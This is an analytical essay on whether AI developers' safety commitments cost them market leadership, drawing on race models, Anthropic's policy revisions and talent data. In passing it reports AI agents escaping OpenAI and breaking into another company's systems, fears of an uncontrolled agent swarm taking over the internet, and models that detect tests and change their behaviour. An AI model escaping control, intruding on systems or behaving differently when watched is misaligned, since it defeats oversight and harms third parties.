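The result depends on how much of the market a lone careful firm keeps. Call this amount *s*. Against a hasty rival, caution earns *s* − 10 and haste earns 35, so caution pays if *s* is above 45. Against a careful rival, caution earns 40 and haste earns (100 − *s*) − 15, which again makes caution pay if *s* is above 45. In general, the threshold is

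half the market + cost of caution − cost of accidents = 50 + 10 − 15 = 45

Caution can therefore be more profitable than haste even if the careful firm loses a few customers, but not if it loses many. The threshold falls as accidents become more expensive for the firm that causes them. If haste cost more than 30 in accidents, caution would be more profitable even for a firm that kept only 30 of the market. If haste cost only 5, the threshold would be 55, and a careful firm would have to gain customers for caution to be more profitable. Both firms would then earn more if both were hasty (45 each) than if both were careful (40 each), so they would have no reason to agree on restraint, however much they harmed everyone else.

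Accidents may also cost one firm more than another, as Axios suggested when it contrasted OpenAI with Google. Suppose that haste costs a large firm 25 and a small one 5, and that a careful firm with a hasty rival keeps 40 percent of the market. The small firm's best choice is haste. The large firm's best choice is caution, because against a hasty rival it earns 30 by being careful and 25 by being hasty. It therefore loses its lead, ending up with 40 percent of the market to the small firm's 60, but earns more than it would have through haste.

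Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make it easier for firms to cooperate on safety, four of which correspond to numbers in the original table. Firms need a large shared gain from caution (40 each) and a large shared loss from haste (35 each), but here the difference is only 5. They also need little exposure if a rival cheats (a careful firm gets 20 when it could have had 35) and little to gain from cheating themselves (55 compared with 40). The fifth condition is trust, but with these numbers trust alone would achieve nothing, because a firm that was certain of its rival's caution would still earn more by hurrying.

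### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

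Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and that victory is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

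or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A team in a crowded race will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up little by gambling. Halving the enmity makes two teams choose total safety.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how much progress has been made. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and it is the same if they also know each other's. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than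 risk-taking, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak and reckless winner.

The most capable team still wins in all of these equilibria. Every team cuts safety, so no team gains on the others, and the race affects how dangerous the winning AI is rather than who builds it. But the model does support the claim that a team that refuses to cut safety will usually lose. If one of the two teams in the first case chose total safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the safer team's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 12.5 percent.

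Commercial AI doesn't have the single finish line that drives these results, as the changes of leader since 2022 show. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. The model behind these results also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whereas the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July broke into another company's systems. Its treatment of information is more realistic, because developers publish their test scores and so know roughly how close their rivals are.

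In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model competition as two periods of sales rather than a race to a finish line. Two identical firms each have a technology that is unsafe with probability *λ*. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it *L* in liability. A firm can release its product in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. Or it can spend the first period on private tests, which may miss a danger, and then decide whether to release. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other arrives.

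The results are simplest when the tests are perfect. Early release then teaches a firm nothing it could not have learned in private, and its expected first-period profit is (1 − *λ*) − *λL*. Choi and colleagues assume that this is negative, so the two firms together would do best to wait. But a firm that goes first also gains

*δ* × (probability that both products are safe) × (*k* − ½)

where *δ* is the weight of second-period profits. To see how large *k* must be to start a race, take illustrative values: a 55 percent chance that the technology is unsafe, liability of 1, equal weight on both periods, and products so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The expected loss from early release is then 0.10, and the gain is 0.45 × (*k* − ½).

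- If the first firm keeps more than about 72 percent of the market, each firm releases early whatever the other does.
- If it keeps between about 61 and 72 percent, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.
- If it keeps less than about 61 percent, both firms wait.

The middle case exists because two firms that release together split the market, so each bears only half of the expected loss. Trust helps in this case, because each firm would wait if it believed the other would too.

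Competition can also lead to too few early releases rather than too many. When two products are similar, a rival's release shows whether one's own product is safe, so if private tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that as the danger grows, the market moves from a race, to too little early release, to a point where nobody would release early even if the firms coordinated. The race also disappears when the first-mover advantage is small. Greater similarity between products makes a rival's release more informative, but it also raises the value of going first, because both products are more likely to be safe and compete later.

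Several of these assumptions fit real developers poorly. The firms are identical, but Google and Anthropic have very different resources. The firms can test and wait, but they cannot spend money to make their products safer, a limit that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. An unsafe product is also discovered within one period and does no harm after its withdrawal. In practice, a flaw can go unnoticed for years, and a model that customers have already downloaded can still do harm after the developer withdraws it.

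The most important number is *k*, and nobody has measured it for AI. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think it is large, including the data a firm gathers from its users and the trouble of replacing an AI assistant that knows one's habits. But American businesses quickly moved spending between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that a firm that delays a release by a few weeks does not lose much of its market for long. Choi and colleagues also describe the advantage a firm gets from using its best model to build the next one. A firm keeps that advantage if it postpones a release but continues to use the model internally. A firm should therefore lose less by promising to delay a release than by promising to slow its research.

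### The 2026 calls for coordinated pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable but equally uncontrolled swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

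Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. In February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he evidently accepts that a company that slowed down alone would lose some of its advantage.

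The heads of several rivals supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry needed to pace the frontier and that his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Such statements could help to end a race driven by fear of missing out, but if moving fast benefits a developer whatever the others do, a rival's promise to slow down only gives it a chance to get ahead.

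Anthropic's share prospectus contains a stronger version of the claim that restraint puts a firm at a disadvantage. As thezvi reads it, the company will not slow frontier development on its own, beyond letting the evaluators in. Its central business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on the process Amodei wants to limit across the industry. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus also warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, though it presents this mainly as a danger that Anthropic's own precautions may not fully offset. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these passages are better evidence of what Anthropic fears than of what would happen.

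Amodei's November essay goes further than the prospectus. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it has voluntarily begun to follow parts of his proposed legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times had little choice. A chief executive also has an interest in describing his company's decisions as sacrifices. Even if Amodei is right, these choices did not stop Anthropic from passing OpenAI in revenue and paying businesses, so they show at most that restraint made its lead smaller.

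### Whether shared rules remove the cost

If restraint puts a firm behind only because its rivals don't share it, a rule for every firm should solve the problem, provided it is enforced. In the two-firm example, a rule that made both firms careful would leave them level and raise their earnings from 35 to 40. But each firm could still gain 15 by breaking the rule, whether or not the other obeyed it. The penalty would have to be above 15, or above 45 if inspectors caught only one breach in three. Evaluators inside the companies would make breaches easier to detect, but a government or a contract would still have to impose the penalty.

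The White House accord has no such penalty, though Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his evaluators. Its outside auditors may make it harder for a company to hide poor controls. But the accord covers how companies supervise their models, not how fast they improve them, so a signatory that slowed down would have no assurance that the others would too.

Binding laws offer more assurance, but so far only a little. California's SB 53 leaves each firm to write its own safety framework, and its penalties are far too small to deter rushed releases. If the market in the example were worth $100 billion, a penalty would have to exceed $15 billion, but the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Choi and colleagues think that risk-based rules like those in the European Union's AI Act may be needed to stop premature releases. They also note that the European Commission proposed postponing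 parts of the Act until 2027. The postponement became law in July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would come closest to removing the disadvantage a firm faces when it slows down alone, because they would limit speed directly. He also wants companies to set standards together until a law passes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

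Competition law makes that interim step risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection, so the law firm considers government involvement important and suggests that Congress may need to create an exemption. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Companies can each announce a slowdown if they decide independently, but then none has any assurance that its rivals will slow down too. A law that binds every developer would avoid both the antitrust risk and this uncertainty about rivals.

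Critics suspect that established companies would benefit most from such a law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) argues that heavy regulation would burden newcomers that lack the money to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the same bill would be 40 percent. Regulators could ask less of smaller firms, and a newcomer wouldn't need evaluation on Anthropic's scale. But if the critics are right, shared rules would help the leaders stay ahead, as well as protecting careful leaders from faster rivals.

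#### Rivals outside the rules

A shared rule protects a careful firm only from competitors that the rule also covers. Suppose both firms in the example follow a rule, and a third firm that isn't covered takes 40 of the market's 100. The first two split the remaining 60 equally, and each earns 20 after spending 10 on caution. That is the same amount a firm earned when it was careful and its rival was not.

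Chinese developers are the most obvious outsiders, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a joint slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which doesn't limit how fast either can develop AI.

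The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) describes a model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips, whereas Amodei relies heavily on restricting China's access to chips. According to the article, a limit on self-improvement may also be impossible to verify, because from the outside a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes.

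Chinese competition is a modest threat for now to American firms' commercial position at home, given DeepSeek's tiny share of American business customers and the gap in test scores. If a law slowed every American developer by a few months, probably none of them would lose its lead among American businesses. A slowdown of several years would be riskier, since customers who switch suppliers easily could switch to Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

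## The case that restraint strengthens a firm

Other people think restraint can make a firm more competitive, because customers trust a careful supplier with more important work, researchers prefer to work for one, and new laws cause it less trouble. Anthropic is the best-known proponent of this view and has an obvious interest in it, but some investment analysts hold a version of it too.

In the two-firm example, caution pays if a firm that is careful alone keeps more than 45 of the market's 100. The original numbers gave it only 30. Suppose instead that some buyers will deal only with the careful firm, and that 30 percent of everyone else chooses it anyway. If the buyers who insist on caution account for a fraction *v* of spending, the careful firm keeps

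100*v* + 30(1 − *v*) = 30 + 70*v*

which is above 45 when *v* is above about 0.21. So the argument doesn't require most customers to care about safety. It is enough if about a fifth of spending comes from buyers who insist on it. Since 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, a fairly small number of cautious companies could make up that fifth.

### Buyers who would pay for an accident

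A business that builds on someone else's model may have to answer for what the model does. Suppose a bank faces a 3 percent chance each year of a $50 million incident with a careless supplier, and a 1 percent chance with a careful one. Its expected annual loss is $1.5 million with the careless supplier and $0.5 million with the careful one, so it should be willing to pay the careful supplier up to $1 million a year more. Someone who uses the same model to plan holidays would pay almost nothing extra.

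Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He thinks the company could build a durable position in finance and healthcare if it turns its relationships there into large deployments while keeping its customers' trust. As AI agents get more access to real systems, a failure can do more damage, and he expects the supplier to face lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust as a result. But Rolfes tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit how it sells its most capable models.

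Buyers have little reason to pay for safety that mainly protects other people. A bank cares whether an agent leaks its customers' records, but frontier safety frameworks largely address dangers such as a stranger using the model to make a biological weapon. A firm could therefore earn a good reputation with banks and still get no commercial return on its most important precautions, unless buyers treat those precautions as a sign that the firm is careful in general.

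### Promises as signals

Buyers can learn something about a firm from a promise that would cost a careless firm more than a careful one. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 20 in extra sales, and a firm can seek it by letting outsiders test every model before release. The tests cost a careful firm 10 and a careless firm 30, because the testers find more faults for the careless firm to fix. The careful firm gains 10 by inviting the testers, while the careless firm would lose 10, so buyers can infer that a firm that invites testers is careful. A statement of values costs almost nothing, so both firms will publish one and buyers will learn nothing from it.

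Anthropic's share prospectus describes several decisions that could work as signals. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports two of them. In April 2026 the company limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. It also opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the US government moved to restrict its government business. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

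The refusal over surveillance and weapons is probably the best signal of the three, because outsiders could see it and the government penalized Anthropic for it. The limited release is harder to interpret, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell freely is also advertising how powerful the model is. The training delay may have hurt Anthropic too, but buyers have to take the company's word for the reason.

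The prospectus also presents safety as part of what sets Anthropic apart. On the first page, the company describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to safety. It also says experts in AI safety and national security sit on the trust that elects most of its directors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to a "different approach from that of a typical company", which includes strict guardrails and vetted access for sensitive uses. Yet thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic may think safety attracts customers but worries shareholders.

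### Hiring and retention

Researchers can judge a developer's safety work much better than most customers can, so a careful firm might recruit them more easily. The most widely quoted evidence comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used public LinkedIn profiles to track moves between companies. It found that engineers were 8 times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

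The newest edition of SignalFire's report (SignalFire, 2026) gives no retention figures for individual AI developers. Zeki Data, a British company, has newer data. It used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten firms up to August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
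|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Arrivals per departure (Zeki, from Nolan) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 | 3 |
| Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki, from Nolan) | 152% | 97% | 27% | not given |

DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, not just its AI staff.

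Anthropic comes first in both datasets, but the retention figures are weak evidence that its mission keeps staff. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and in April 2022 Anthropic had only about 40 employees. Even with 200 hires, chance could easily move its rate by five points, so its two-point lead over DeepMind means little. Retention can also be high for reasons other than loyalty. Fortune (2025) notes that rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete clauses to keep researchers. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, the companies best at keeping engineers were Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon.

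The ratios also depend on how fast a company is growing, because a firm that hires thousands of people will have many arrivals for each departure even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. Estimating how many people each firm would lose in a year from a staff of 100 roughly corrects for this. Anthropic, with 22 arrivals per departure, has a net gain of 21 people each time one leaves, so to grow by 152 percent it would lose about 7. OpenAI has a net gain of 4.7 people per departure, so to grow by 97 percent it would lose about 21. These estimates combine growth rates averaged over several years with ratios for 2025, and they make retention look better at whichever firm has more new recruits, since few people leave in their first months. Still, the threefold difference is large enough that Anthropic probably did keep its researchers better than OpenAI did.

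#### Mission, pay and share value

Money is the main rival explanation for Anthropic's appeal to employees. An employee who received $100,000 of shares in 2023 had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before dilution and limits on selling, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). The stake of someone who joined in late 2025 had already grown fivefold. Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, and Mills reported in August that interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money.

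The best evidence that a firm's mission helps it keep staff comes from 2025, when Meta reportedly offered several Anthropic employees tens of millions of dollars. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* reports that Amodei refused to match the offers and that many employees stayed. Amodei has an interest in this story and told a version of it on a podcast, as OODA Loop reports. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so employees who expected anything like that growth also had a financial reason to stay.

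OpenAI's shares had also become very valuable before any listing, yet it seems to have lost researchers about three times as fast as Anthropic, so share value alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's advantage. But a safety mission isn't always enough to keep people either. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that emphasises safety, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta in June 2025, a few months after investors had valued it at $32 billion, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

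People who leave DeepMind also seem to be motivated mostly by things other than safety. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of them went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Meta would be a surprising second choice if safety were the main attraction. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Zeki's researchers add that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, partly to keep rivals from benefiting. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work and engineers' liking for Claude, and did not mention safety.

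A company that recruits people for its mission can also lose them over it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the newly listed company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it. The people most likely to resign over safety are the ones who joined because of it, and they may be the hardest for a careful firm to replace, even though a few resignations barely change a ratio of 22 arrivals to one departure.

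### Compliance before the law requires it

A firm that adopts precautions early may save money when a law makes them compulsory. When California's SB 53 began to require frontier safety frameworks, companies that had already published one mostly just had to maintain it, while large developers without one had to write it and build the testing to support it.

Whether early compliance saves a firm money depends on how likely the law is to pass. If controls cost 10 to build now and 15 to add in a hurry later, a firm that cares only about cost should build them now if the chance of the law is above two in three. A later start date also makes waiting more attractive, because the firm can use its money for something else in the meantime. The European Union therefore reduced the reward for firms that had prepared early when it postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The advantage of preparing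 early may be small in any case. Rolfes doesn't consider regulation much of an obstacle for Anthropic, which in his view simply has to follow each country's rules. If he is right, its rivals could do the same when they need to.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its strategy for influencing competitors a "race to the top". The idea is that a careful firm that succeeds commercially makes caution look profitable, or at least affordable, and rivals copy its precautions to avoid losing customers, staff or public approval.

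In the two-firm example, suppose trust lets a lone careful firm keep 60 of the market. It earns 50, and its hasty rival earns 40 − 15 = 25. The rival would earn 40 if it became careful too, so it does, and the market splits equally again. The first firm's earnings fall from 50 to 40, which is still better than the 35 it would earn if both were hasty, but it no longer has a lead. The more successful the race to the top is, the sooner the careful firm loses its advantage. Restraint could then be good for the whole industry, and affordable for the firm that began it, without giving that firm a lasting lead.

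Developers have copied some of one another's commitments. Anthropic published a frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei did. But commercial pressure is only one possible cause, since governments were also asking for frameworks, most visibly at the Seoul summit. Copying can also weaken standards. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, it gave any rival with a similar pledge a reason to do the same.

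### The market for lemons

The case for restraint depends heavily on buyers being able to recognise a careful firm. The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars, where a bad car can look like a good one, to show what can happen when buyers can't tell the difference. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a careful firm's product, which costs 85 to make, and 60 for a careless firm's product, which costs 50. If half of the suppliers are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay the average value, 80. The careful suppliers then lose 5 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Buyers come to expect only careless products and pay 60. The trade that remains is less valuable, because a careless product is worth only 10 more than it costs to make, while a careful one was worth 15 more. The careful suppliers would survive only if they made up more than 62.5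 percent of the market at the start.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing can't charge more for them, because a careless competitor can use the same marketing language. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital investors, in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small, and the investors gave opinions rather than reporting what they had paid for.

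Anthropic's main rivals make similar claims. Google has its AI principles, OpenAI has its safety framework, and Microsoft offers tools for responsible AI development. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated Microsoft's tools strong on measurement but found that they provide no independent assurance and no signal buyers can use. They also note that Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. A customer who chose one of these suppliers for its internal safety work would have had little way of knowing how these changes affected the product.

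More openness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A firm that publishes its model's weaknesses helps competitors, regulators and people who want to sue it, which puts it at a disadvantage to firms that say little. Buyers may also give it little credit, because nobody has checked what it disclosed.

Akerlof's model is too pessimistic about AI in one respect, because businesses buy from the same suppliers repeatedly and can learn which models leak data or give false answers. They can't learn much this way about rare disasters, since a careless supplier may go years without one. The lemons problem is therefore worst for the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address.

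### Independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify AI systems at several levels, much as the LEED scheme certifies green buildings. A basic certificate would rely on evidence that responsible developers already collect, such as test results and incident records. Higher levels would require proof that a system benefits the people it affects. They examined ten existing standards, laws and labels and found that only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gives buyers a strong signal.

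The most encouraging precedent for supporters of AI certification is SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data. No law required it, but large businesses began to ask their suppliers for it, and companies that wanted to sell to them had to get it. AI certification could spread the same way, especially if banks, hospitals and governments demanded it.

The Digital Trust Council, which published the proposal, supports certification, and not all of the paper's answers to objections are convincing. The paper says certification is feasible because developers already produce most of the evidence. But it also says that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that pre-release tests miss what happens in use. Certification that relied on existing tests would have the same faults. Developers also replace their models every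 few months, so a certificate could soon describe a product that is no longer sold.

Certifiers can also become too close to the industry, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge. They want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with AI companies and to publish their methods. But an evaluator with a contract as large as the one Anthropic reportedly gave Accenture has a financial reason to keep its client happy. Public funding or a levy on the whole industry would reduce the conflict, but a government would probably have to impose either one.

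A successful certificate might also do little to keep the firms that earned it first in the lead. Once most large buyers required SOC 2, it no longer distinguished one supplier from another. If most large buyers came to require AI certification too, it would mainly keep careless firms from taking business from careful ones.

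## The case that commitments bend before they affect leadership

A third view is that commitments rarely change who leads in AI, because firms don't keep them for long enough. On this view, when a commitment starts to hold a firm back, the firm rewrites it, and computing power, capital and distribution decide who leads, as they would have without the commitment. The claim that firms rewrite their commitments is the easier one to check, because companies publish their policies and often list the changes.

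### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original wording, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. Until it changed the text, however, the rule applied regardless of what rivals did.

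Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company must delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
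- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's new rule doesn't require it to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the old promise would have hurt the company most. If Anthropic applies the rule correctly, it can use up its lead but can't fall behind a careless competitor because of the rule. The main claim, that commitments let less careful rivals overtake a firm, therefore can't be true of this promise as it now stands.

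The threshold for a "highly capable" model is also high. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. In July Anthropic specified that a constant pace doesn't count as acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic could therefore automate much of its research before either duty applied. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

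Anthropic justifies the change mainly by arguing that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead, though it concedes that this had not yet happened. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

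On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Critics can argue that Anthropic changed the rule just as it was about to apply. The company can respond that it was a bad rule because it depended on a firm's subjective judgment of its own model and penalized the firm for an honest answer.

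The changelog also records many smaller changes, and they don't all loosen the policy.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | New capability thresholds, but no more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
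| February 2026 | Conditional duties replace the pause promise; regular risk reports and public safety goals added | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The trust that elects most directors can request outside reviews of risk reports and approves the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

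Two of the changes that loosened Anthropic's commitments came when the old rule had become inconvenient. Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments after finishing a round of evaluations three days late. It narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Most of the changes that tightened its commitments concern what Anthropic tells people, and they burden it less than a delay would.

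### Clauses about rivals at other developers

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about competitors to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause and to a change that made testing for disinformation optional.

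OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's new rule, because OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it announces an exception. But the condition about overall risk lets OpenAI relax its safeguards most easily when the rest of the industry is least safe, because if an attacker can already get help from a rival's model, a second source of the same help adds little risk. If several developers had such a clause, each could loosen its safeguards a little toward those of the least careful developer, and the next could cite that change to justify its own.

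Other companies also made their promises depend on the rest of the industry in the frameworks they published in 2025, though later versions may differ. Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its most serious risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. Microsoft and Amazon compared the help a model gives with what existing tools offer. Such a comparison can weaken a commitment without any rewriting, because each new release by a competitor raises the baseline. METR found that xAI's framework had no condition for halting development.

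OpenAI's latest changes made its safety policy stricter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI also tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, and its new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November it announced that it trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Evidently, pressure on a firm doesn't always come from competitors, and a damaging incident can lead it to make its policy stricter.

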